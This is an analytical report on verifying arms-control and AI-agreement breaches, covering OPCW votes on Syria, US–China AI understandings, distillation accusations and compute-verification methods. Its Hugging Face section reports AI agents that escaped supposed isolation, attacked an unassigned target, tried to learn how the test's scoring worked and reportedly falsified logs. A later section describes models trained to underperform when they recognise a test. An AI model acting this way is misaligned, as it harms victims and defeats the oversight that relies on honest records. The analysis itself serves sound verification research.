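Across all regions, 57 members did not vote. Of these, 43 had not registered for the session. The rest were out of the room or had lost their vote because they owed the OPCW money. Some of these governments may have been indifferent, but sending a delegation to The Hague is expensive for a small state, and the session took place during the pandemic.

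### The objections of non-aligned states

The Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 members, many of which refused to join either bloc in the Cold War. It makes joint statements at the OPCW, but its members don't all vote the same way. Matching the 2021 roll call to the Movement's membership shows that about 30 members voted to suspend Syria's rights, nine voted against and a little over 30 abstained. Chile, Ghana, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia voted for the suspension, so membership does not commit a government to neutrality. Several members that withheld their support explained why, and their arguments deserve an answer on the merits.

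India gave the most detailed explanation of its vote. In the Indian Embassy in the Netherlands' *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (2018), India accepted that perpetrators must answer for chemical attacks. But it objected that the treaty gives the Technical Secretariat no power to name them, and that members were therefore in effect amending the treaty without following the rules for amendments. It also complained that the decision would give the Director-General unchecked power and make the investigator a judge, and that the sponsors had not consulted widely enough.

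The objection that investigators should not also act as judges has some merit, because people who look for a culprit can become attached to their own theory. It looks weaker after 2021, when the Secretariat reported its findings and a conference of governments decided on the consequences. India, which abstained this time, had by then dropped most of its legal case and asked only for dialogue and an impartial investigation under the treaty's own procedures (India, 2021).

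Pakistan (2021) complained of the "tyranny of numbers" and argued that attribution belongs to the Security Council, while the OPCW should remain a technical body. It feared that frequent votes would make the organisation lose the support of outvoted states. South Africa (2021) regretted that members had not reached consensus on such a serious matter and warned of polarisation "along geo-political lines". It added that reported use of chemical weapons should have consequences when "founded on conclusive evidence". This sounds stricter than the investigators' standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", though South Africa did not say the case against Syria failed to meet it.

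Syria or Russia could have blocked each of the alternatives. A treaty amendment fails if a single state votes against it at the amendment conference, so Syria could have stopped one. Russia could have vetoed a Security Council decision, as it had in 2017. A decision by consensus would have required Syria to agree to its own punishment. Whatever the motives of India, Pakistan and South Africa, the procedures they preferred would have left Syria's attacks without an official culprit. Their worry about the future is still reasonable, because a majority that can stretch a treaty to punish a guilty state can later do the same to an innocent one, and governments with few allies have the most to lose.

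The State of Palestine (2021) voted against the suspension, describing the OPCW as a technical organisation and asking that the treaty apply equally to all members. It also had a quarrel with the United States, one of the main supporters of the decision. In 2018 the United States had tried to add a footnote to a conference report saying that some members did not recognise Palestine as a state, and in 2021 it dissociated itself from Palestine's appointment to a conference committee. Palestine may well have meant what it said about equal treatment, but its vote can't show this, because resentment of the United States would have led to the same vote.

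Iran's explanation is weaker evidence of how third countries judge accusations, because Iran was fighting on the Syrian government's side. Iran (2021) called the investigators' mandate illegal and spoke of a "premeditated scenario" against Syria.

### Elections to the Executive Council

Members also judge each other when they elect the OPCW's Executive Council. Each region has a fixed number of seats and normally agrees on its candidates. When a region has more candidates than seats, delegates from all regions vote by ballot. Russia has lost four of these votes in a row.

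| Year | Eastern European candidates elected | Votes for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | 65, one short of the minimum |
| 2025 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine (99) | 51 |
| 2026 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) | 46 |

TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026) gives Russia's vote totals and mentions the 2024 defeat without figures. Ukraine's total for 2025 comes from its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, in Censor.NET's *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

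The announced results give totals but don't show how each country voted. In a roll call, allies, trading partners and voters at home can reward or punish a government for its vote, so the vote reflects partly what the government believes and partly what it wants others to see. A secret ballot removes much of that pressure, but it also lets a government promise its vote to one candidate and give it to another. In 2022 a group of states that included Russia asked for a secret ballot to choose a conference's vice-chairs (OPCW, 2022). They may have expected to do better if nobody could see who voted with them. The conference elected Croatia and Latvia for Eastern Europe.

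The secret ballot makes the result harder to interpret, because analysts can't match a country's vote to its speeches or follow its votes from one year to the next. Delegates are also choosing between candidates, and may prefer Poland for reasons that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body* reports that Sybiha treats the 2026 result as a judgement on Russia's compliance. The dates only partly support this. Russia first lost its seat in November 2023, a year before the OPCW published its first laboratory finding of tear gas in samples from Ukraine. That defeat may reflect the invasion as a whole, Ukraine's own accusations, or irritation with Russia's conduct in The Hague. Three OPCW reports on tear gas may have contributed to the later fall from 65 votes to 51, but the war had also lasted two years longer by then. The further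 fall to 46 in 2026 is weaker evidence of lost support than it seems, because only two seats were open and each ballot had room for fewer names.

Russia blames its defeat on the voting system. In TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026), Russian envoy Vladimir Tarabrin says the "unfair voting formula" forced Russia and its supporters to vote for their own rivals. The three candidates received 274 votes in total, exactly what 137 ballots with two names each would produce. If that is how the votes were cast, 46 ballots named Russia and one rival, and the other 91 named both Poland and Estonia. Had Russia's supporters been free to leave the second line blank, Poland and Estonia would still have had 91 votes each to Russia's 46, so the formula made the defeat look bigger but did not cause it.

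Tarabrin's other complaint has more merit. He says that countries with shared military commitments now hold over a third of the Council's 41 seats. The Council needs 28 votes for a decision on substance, so a bloc of 14 can prevent one but cannot pass one alone.

His deputy, Azar Dzhioev, warned in TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections* (2026) that any member could now demand a vote to reject a regional candidate it disliked. Some states not aligned with Russia have also been uneasy about the elections. At the 2024 conference, South Africa took up the African Group's concerns about the procedure and argued that the rules allow more than one round of voting.

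### Iraq, arms sales and selective enforcement

People explaining why so many governments hesitate to accept accusations often begin with the mistaken claims the United States made in 2003 about Iraq's weapons. Observers who remember those claims have good reason to give less weight to later American accusations.

The public explanations contain little sign of that memory. Of the nine abstainers who spoke in November 2022, only Mexico mentioned Iraq, and it cited UNMOVIC, the commission of UN inspectors that the Council set up for Iraq in 1999, as an example of a proper investigation with a detailed mandate. India, Pakistan, Palestine and South Africa did not mention Iraq in their statements on Syria. This is only weak evidence that they had forgotten it, because diplomats often leave out the reasons that would cause the most offence.

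France, Germany and Chile all resisted the American case for war in 2003, and all three voted for both OPCW decisions on Syria. So a government that rejected the Iraq claims can still accept a later accusation. By 2021 governments could rely on reports by OPCW investigators instead of American intelligence, which may be why memories of 2003 mattered less. Voting records can't show how much those memories influenced the votes, since every government voting knew about Iraq. Researchers could learn more from an experiment that gives people the same accusation with and without a reminder of 2003.

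Arms sales explain some votes, but not as well as alliances do. India, Algeria and Viet Nam have long depended on Russian weapons, but all three abstained on suspending Syria's rights, although Moscow wanted a vote against. Their need for spare parts could still have kept them from voting for the suspension. Trade explains votes less well than arms sales do. China is the largest buyer of Brazil's and Chile's exports, yet both countries voted for the suspension while China voted against it.

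Russian state media probably affected these votes less than they affect public opinion. Diplomats at the 2022 meetings had Russia's documents and had heard the American and Ukrainian replies. Their votes therefore don't show what people in Kenya or India believe about the laboratories, which only surveys could establish.

The belief that powerful states enforce rules selectively has better support as an explanation, because some governments openly give it as their reason. Singapore abstained on a UN text about human rights in Syria because, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Explanation of Vote on the Country-Specific Resolution on Syria, 16 November 2022* (2022), resolutions on single countries were "highly selective and driven by political considerations". The ministry added that the vote was not based on the substance of the human rights issues. Yet Singapore had voted for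 both OPCW decisions on Syria, which concerned a treaty that Syria had joined, and the second of which followed investigators' reports. One country can't establish a general rule, but Singapore's abstention clearly did not mean that it thought Syria was innocent.

### Whether third countries are persuaded

Most of the third countries that voted for or against suspending Syria's rights accepted the case against it well enough to vote for suspension. Russia persuaded none of the Security Council's elected members to support its proposed inquiry into the Ukrainian laboratories. The difference in the quality of the evidence would have mattered less if third countries automatically distrusted or followed the West. Ghana, for example, voted to suspend Syria's rights and later found no compelling case against Ukraine and the United States.

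Many governments that abstained seem to have been protecting the forum, though their concerns differed: South Africa's was consensus, India's was the text of the treaty, and Norway's was the value of future complaints. Indifference may account for some absences, but it is a poor explanation for abstentions that governments gave reasons for. Some abstainers also used the dispute to press for a verification protocol. Lentzos and Francese credit Russia with forcing delegations to discuss verification even as they voted down its proposals.

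A government that says it is protecting the forum may instead be protecting a friendly state. The best check is whether it applies the same rule when the accuser and the accused change places. India does fairly well on this test. In 2021 it wanted Western states to pursue their charge against Syria through consultation and the treaty's own procedures, and in 2022 it gave Russia much the same answer. The call by 34 countries and the European Union for the OPCW to identify those behind the tear gas attacks in Ukraine could provide another test. To be consistent, states that opposed attribution in Syria on legal grounds should also oppose it in Ukraine, and should still oppose it if Russia asks for the same inquiry into Ukrainian forces.

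## AI commitments made so far and the first accusations

When Ukraine accuses Russia of using tear gas, both governments at least accept that the CWC bans it as a method of warfare. Governments have promised each other far less about AI. In late November 2026, the closest things to rules that one state could accuse another of breaking were two arrangements between the United States and China, a Council of Europe treaty, and a new organisation that China is promoting.

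### What governments have agreed

After Chinese leader Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, each government published its own list of results. One of the eight items in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), covers AI. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has almost the same wording but refers to "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred name for AI.

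The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new name. Beijing replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The wording could matter in a dispute. If an ordinary program shut down a foreign power grid, the government responsible could argue that the channel did not cover the program because it was not a super intelligence.

A government could conceal a serious incident without breaking either version, because neither requires anyone to report one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel. Specialists who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries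 out tasks on its own) getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. An agent that quietly copied files from a foreign database would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

The two governments may still fill these gaps. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had chaired a first session in September, with the next due on 27 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But investigating an incident would require far more openness than exchanging test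 methods, and Trump had ruled out much sharing. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters after the September summit, "I'm not looking to open it up."

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a legally binding treaty, and RPC's *Part 4* (2026), a law firm's guide to AI regulation, calls it the main international agreement of that kind on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. The EU ratified it in May 2026. Its members must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

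The convention's dispute clause requires members that disagree about how to interpret or apply it to seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, with help from the conference of members if they want it. Article V of the BWC offered roughly the same before 1991. Members report on their own compliance, and the convention has no inspectors. It also excludes national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect their national security, so the accusations most likely to cause a crisis fall outside it.

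China took no part in negotiating that treaty and has proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. They write that Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Their briefing mentions no limit on what members may build or do, and no procedure for complaints. An organization for sharing technology may not need a complaints procedure, but without one it would be of little use to a state that suspected another member of doing something dangerous.

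| Commitment | Text | Definition of a breach | Fact-finder | Dispute clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Two separate statements, a few sentences each | None | None | None |
| US–China understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | No joint text | None | None | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binding treaty | None beyond failing to meet its broad duties | None; members report on themselves | Negotiation or other peaceful means |
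| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Founding agreement with 29 signatories | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### The November understanding

On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans in charge of military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The passage does not mention military decisions, and it presents these steps as something Xi urged, not something the leaders had agreed.

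It is unclear whether Trump and Xi agreed on anything specific. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China and travelled with Trump, so he was well placed to know, but he also had a reason to make the trip sound productive. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump spoke the same day of "joint guardrails". This supports the idea that the leaders agreed on something, but doesn't show what. Xi's general remark about human control is equally consistent with his having made a specific promise or none.

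The lack of a joint text is modest evidence against Bessent's version, because the two governments have put other agreements in writing. During the same visit, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Both governments also published the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The evidence is only modest because leaders sometimes leave sensitive understandings unwritten.

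Even if China accepted Bessent's account in full, it would still be unclear what the agreement forbids, because he described it in three ways that cover very different things. In remarks that appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

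| Event | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | "No major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down a missile without human approval | Breach | Probably no breach | No breach |
| An officer launches a drone swarm, which then picks its own targets | Breach | Depends on the scale | No breach |
| An officer approves 200 computer-chosen targets in ten minutes | Depends on what counts as involvement | Depends on what counts as autonomous | No breach |
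| An AI system starts a large attack by itself | Breach | Breach | Breach |

On the broadest reading, the United States may already be in breach, since its navy has long had guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically, though it presumably did not mean to promise to switch them off. The case of the officer who has three seconds for each of 200 targets is more worrying. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Both governments could then cite the fact that a human had pressed a button as evidence that they had complied.

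TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. If the United States accused China of letting an AI system direct an attack, China could deny the facts, deny that the attack was major, or deny that Xi had ever promised anything. The last two denials would require no false evidence. Even an honest accuser would struggle, because it could not show which rule the accused had accepted. For now, an accusation under the understanding would be a dispute about what Trump and Xi said in a meeting, though the understanding may still do some good if it encourages the two armed forces to write their own rules.

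### The charge of copying American models

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. American companies object when a competitor does it to their models without permission, because the competitor gets some of the benefit of their expensive research just by asking the models questions.

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by people linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the most detailed public accusation in February 2026, saying that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April the White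 House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned federal agencies of industrial-scale distillation by foreign entities, mainly in China. The Chinese government rejected the accusation as groundless.

Anthropic said it had compared internet addresses, technical details of the requests and signs of shared infrastructure, and that some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that some of the prompts were requests for Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, which is useful for training another model. It published totals and descriptions but not the underlying logs. It had decent reasons to withhold them, since logs can expose customers and help future offenders avoid detection. But this leaves outsiders in much the same position as when a government bases an accusation on secret intelligence.

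DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies and got much of the attention, but its 150,000 exchanges were only about 1% of the total. Companies often question a competitor's model to compare it with their own, and such testing could more easily explain 150,000 exchanges than 13 million. The case that DeepSeek's purpose was copying therefore depends heavily on what the prompts contained, which only Anthropic and the account holders can see in full.

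Outsiders can also test the Chinese models directly. If a model calls itself Claude, that is weak evidence that it was deliberately trained on Claude's outputs, because the public internet contains a lot of text written by Claude and ChatGPT, and any developer who collects web pages will pick some of it up. DeepSeek made a similar point during peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in 2025. It told the reviewers that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though its web data might contain some. As a hypothetical example, if a distilled model would call itself Claude in 60% of tests and a model trained on ordinary web pages would do so in 30%, the likelihood ratio is two. Someone who thought the charge 10% likely should then raise that estimate to only about 18%.

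These grounds are not enough to dismiss the charge. Anthropic can see its own traffic, and it would risk embarrassment if it named companies on weak evidence that a court or a partner might later examine. But it also competes with those companies and has argued for tighter limits on chip sales to China, so it had something to gain from the accusation. The claim of large-scale questioning through disguised accounts seems well supported. It is harder for outsiders to judge who directed the questioning and how much it improved the Chinese models. A neutral reviewer could learn more by comparing Anthropic's logs with the three companies' training records, but nobody has the authority to demand either.

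Anthropic complained that the companies had broken its terms of service and its ban on access from China. Those are a private company's rules, so even complete proof that they were broken would not establish a breach of any commitment in the table above.

### How investigators traced the Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, somebody broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking ability. On 26 August OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published reports the same day. The public had a named source and outside reviews within about six weeks of the intrusion, whereas the OPCW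 took nearly five years to attribute the Douma attack.

Attribution was quick mainly because OpenAI, the party responsible, came forward. Its admission is strong evidence that the agents were its own, since it had little to gain from a false confession and the admission led to a Senate inquiry. A victim in Hugging Face's position can study what reached its own servers, but it cannot read the agents' reasoning or their messages to each other, because the company running the agents normally holds those records.

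METR's findings were largely of that second kind. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had thought were isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. It also judged that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Such conclusions require access to the agents' messages and reasoning, so the reviewers depended on the company under review for complete records. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Investigators in such a case have to compare the developer's logs with the victim's, because they can't safely rely on either set alone.

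If OpenAI had kept quiet, or if the agents had belonged to a company whose government protected it, Hugging Face would have had good evidence of an intrusion but much weaker evidence of its source. Many people would probably have suspected a foreign state. METR's account also raises an attribution problem that the chemical cases do not. OpenAI's agents chose a target that nobody had assigned to them, whereas the helicopter crew that flew over Douma was following orders. A government could therefore truthfully deny ordering such an attack even if a system belonging to one of its country's companies was responsible.

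American officials have not always been careful on this point. In the CNBC interview, as quoted by Frudd, Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. He may have been thinking of criminals and spies, but the best-documented attack of the year came from an American company's agents. Even when an attack does use a Chinese model, that does not identify the attacker, because Chinese developers let anyone download many of their models.

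An OpenAI agent accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only after a delay. Even a short delay can lead to lost evidence, because many computer systems delete or overwrite old logs. It also leaves the affected government dependent on the developer's version of events. The US–China channel would not have helped, because Australia has no part in it. Triolo told VOA that a notification system would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Without such rules, the US government might not have known there was an incident to report to Australia.

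## Whether breaches of an AI agreement would be harder to prove than chemical weapons use

The United States and China have not agreed on an AI rule precise enough for a breach to be clearly identified. If they did, an accuser would still have to prove the breach, and software, unlike a chemical weapon, leaves no physical residue for a laboratory to test. This is a good reason to expect accusations of breaking an AI agreement to be harder to settle than accusations of using chemical weapons, but it applies much more to some rules than to others.

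| | Chemical weapons use | Breach of an AI agreement | Harder to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible event | Casualties, gas, spent munitions | Often none | AI |
| Physical trace | Residues in soil, wood and blood | Buildings, chips and power use, but nothing from the software itself | AI, except at large sites |
| Decay of evidence | Traces fade over hours or weeks | An operator can erase a log in seconds, but a copy held elsewhere does not fade | Depends on records kept beforehand |
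| Copying | Laboratories can use up a sample | Anyone can copy a log or a model exactly | Mixed |
| Dual use | Chlorine and tear gas have lawful uses | The same chips run permitted and prohibited work | AI |
| Clarity of the rule | Use in war is plainly banned | A number can be clear; a "dangerous capability" is not | Depends on the rule |
| Access | Inspectors need the site and the victims | Inspectors may need a company's or an army's most valuable secrets | AI |
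| Attribution | The attacker has usually left | A large data centre has an address and an owner | Chemical, at large sites |
| Intent | The way a chemical was released often reveals it | Irrelevant to a numerical cap | Chemical, for a cap |

Comparing breaches of an AI agreement with chemical weapons use is a little unfair to AI, because chemical attacks leave victims, while most proposed AI rules would forbid something much earlier, such as training a model. Secret production of a banned weapon is a closer parallel, and inspectors have struggled with that too, as they did in Assad's Syria. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that it took defectors to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. Some of the difficulty of proving an AI breach therefore comes from banning preparation instead of use, and would exist even if no software were involved.

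Inspectors of older weapons could use instruments to tell banned weapons from permitted ones, but no comparable instrument can measure what an AI model will do before it does it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though the 1987 missile treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons.

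Access to data centres is also more sensitive, because they may hold a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished product. A thief who copied the weights would have most of what the developer spent years building. Coe and Vaynman described the same conflict between transparency and security in arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes easing this conflict with computers that test a secret model and release only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail".

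Attribution may be easier than it was at Douma, where investigators had to work out who was flying a helicopter. It can still go wrong when a cloud company rents its chips to customers, or when a government says it did not know what a company was doing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring data-centre owners and governments to report any violation they find. Failure to report could then indicate complicity. It is much easier to prove whether and when a government filed a report than whether it gave a secret order, although an honest government can also fail to report a violation because it missed it.

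### A cap on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals, four of which would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. The caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

A cap looks like the clearest rule a treaty could contain. It requires no proof of purpose, unlike the bans in the BWC and CWC. But nobody reads training compute off a meter. It is usually an estimate:

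training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from each other and sometimes fail. Suppose everyone agrees that a state ran 100,000 chips for 120 days, that each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that the treaty's cap is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At full speed, the chips would have done about 1.04 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

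| Utilisation | Training compute | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 22% below |
| 38.6% | 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | At the cap |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 30% above |

The accuser can defend a value of 50% and the accused a value of 30%, so each can support its case with a credible calculation without disputing the observed facts. An outsider who thought every value between 30% and 50% equally likely should put the chance of a breach at 57%, which would meet a "more likely than not" standard but fall far short of a criminal one.

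The other terms in the calculation are also open to dispute. If the accused shows that the chips spent 28 of the 120 days serving customers, even the 50% estimate falls just below the cap. The treaty would have to specify whether abandoned attempts count, whether later rounds of training count toward the same total, and how to count low-precision arithmetic, which many chips do about twice as fast.

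A large breach is much easier to prove. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, the same 100,000 chips would have exceeded it at any utilisation between 30% and 50%, so the accuser would only need to prove how many chips ran, how long they ran, and that they were training one model.

The accused state or its companies would hold the best evidence: the developer's training logs, saved copies of the model and records of chip use. A cloud provider may have billing records and an electricity supplier will have meter readings, but both companies are usually in the accused state's territory. The accused could understate chip utilisation, record one training run as two or invent customer work to account for unexplained chip hours. An accuser acting in bad faith could pick the highest plausible utilisation figure and say that its source is secret.

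No government had solved this verification problem even at home by April 2026. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Ansari also lists ways to get a stronger model without crossing a threshold: distilling a larger model into a smaller one, enlarging a model after its initial training, or using more computing power when the model is in use. A state might do all this and remain within the cap, so an accuser could be right that the state had defeated the purpose of the agreement and still fail to prove a breach.

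### A ban on undeclared large data centres

Under this rule, states would have to declare every data centre with more than a certain number of AI chips. The accuser would have to show that a site exists, that it holds more than that number, and that the other state did not declare it. The list of declarations would show whether the site was declared, and satellite images can provide much of the evidence that it exists if it is big enough.

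Cooling equipment can reveal a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. At smaller sites, the equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket.

The table shows their estimates and how long each site would take to reach two caps, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation. The lower cap is the strictest in their comparison.

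| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | Visible signs | Time to reach 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 116 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling plant unusual for the building's size | 3.2 years | 3 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Ordinary commercial chillers | 32 years | 29 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Fits in a shipping container | 317 years | 289 days |

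How easy a breach is to prove depends heavily on how low the cap is. To break the higher cap in secret, a government would need either a site that is hard to hide or many smaller ones working together, but it could break the lower cap in a month inside an ordinary commercial building.

The detection limit of 10 MW is uncertain because it rests mainly on one open-source classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the operators of these sites were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

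Counts of chips are too incomplete to rule out such sites. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably belong to ordinary firms, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters like the one in the compute example.

An accused government could admit that a data center exists but say it is used to mine cryptocurrency or forecast the weather. Both need a lot of power day and night, and a satellite image can't rule them out. Inspectors who got inside could count the chips, but the operator might have removed the chips first. Even then, the empty racks, cooling plant and power lines would be hard to explain, and chemical investigators seldom have evidence that lasts as long.

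Third countries can check much of this evidence themselves by buying images from commercial satellite companies and comparing dates. The accuser could still mislead them by presenting an ordinary warehouse as a data centre, which is why a visit matters.

### A ban on a named capability

A treaty might instead ban states from training or deploying a model that can, for example, attack a power grid without human help. This rule is closest to what governments fear, but it is the hardest to apply, because people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether the model "can" carry out such an attack.

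If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts at a simulated attack, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The accuser could report the 97% as proof of the capability, while the accused could report that the model usually fails. Results also depend on which tools the testers give the model and how well they write its instructions. A treaty could specify all of these conditions in advance, but then a developer would know which test its model needed to fail.

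If the model is public, anyone can test it. Otherwise the developer holds the model, its internal test results and the staff messages about them. The developer could give inspectors a weaker model or train the real one to do badly when it recognises a test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how secure hardware could confirm that inspectors are testing the same weights the developer uses. It adds that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so inspectors with the right model may still miss what it can do. A test that finds no dangerous capability is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

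It would be particularly hard to prove that a state had trained such a model in secret. Chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with much of a physical footprint, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that the research needs relatively few chips. The paper judges AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes. If inspectors did find a banned model, the developer could delete it in front of them and keep a copy on a drive elsewhere.

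A ban on deployment is easier to enforce when a model acts in the world, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Even then, an attack would prove that a system had done the damage, but the treaty might require proof of what the model could do reliably and who chose to use it.

### Counting chips

Baker and colleagues distinguish between breaking rules on computing power by lying about declared work and breaking them by hiding undeclared work. A state needs only one of these methods to succeed, so strong checks on declared work are of little use if nobody looks for hidden chips.

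Chip accounting begins with a register of every AI chip, its owner and its location. Inspectors visit the declared sites, check a random sample of serial numbers and install cameras to check that nobody removes the chips. New chips go on the register when they leave the factory. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, which makes this more practical. Scher and Thiergart trust this method more than searching for secret buildings. A missing chip is hard to spot because it looks much like any other computer part.

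Inspectors then have to account for what the chips did. In the illustrative case, 100,000 chips running for 120 days provide 288 million chip-hours. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation would take about 7 million of them, or 2.4%. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for nearly 98% of the chip-hours, and a power meter with a 5% error would not be accurate enough. Baker and colleagues list estimating utilisation and power use among the problems that still need research.

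Remote checks can help inspectors track where chips are. A server sends a coded message to a chip and times the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. This works only if the chip's cryptographic key stays secret, since anyone with the key could answer from somewhere else. In 2026, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a bill that would require location tracking on exported advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

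### Recording what the chips do

Chips could record their own work. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which can log the chip's activity and sign the log with the chip's key. This could give inspectors the most detailed view. But the accused state may have physical control of the chips for years, and may even have made them. Baker and colleagues warn of severe security problems, and inspectors might have to insist on replacing chips that are not secure enough.

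Network monitoring avoids having to trust the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* and a working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describe how inspectors could use such records later without seeing everything:

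1. Devices on the network cables capture the data passing through them.
2. For each block of data, the system computes a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing one digit of the data changes the hash.
3. Inspectors receive the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspectors choose a random sample, and the operator must load the matching data into a secure computer. If the hashes differ, the operator has altered the data.
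5. The secure computer checks the work and releases only the kind of answer that both sides agreed on beforehand.

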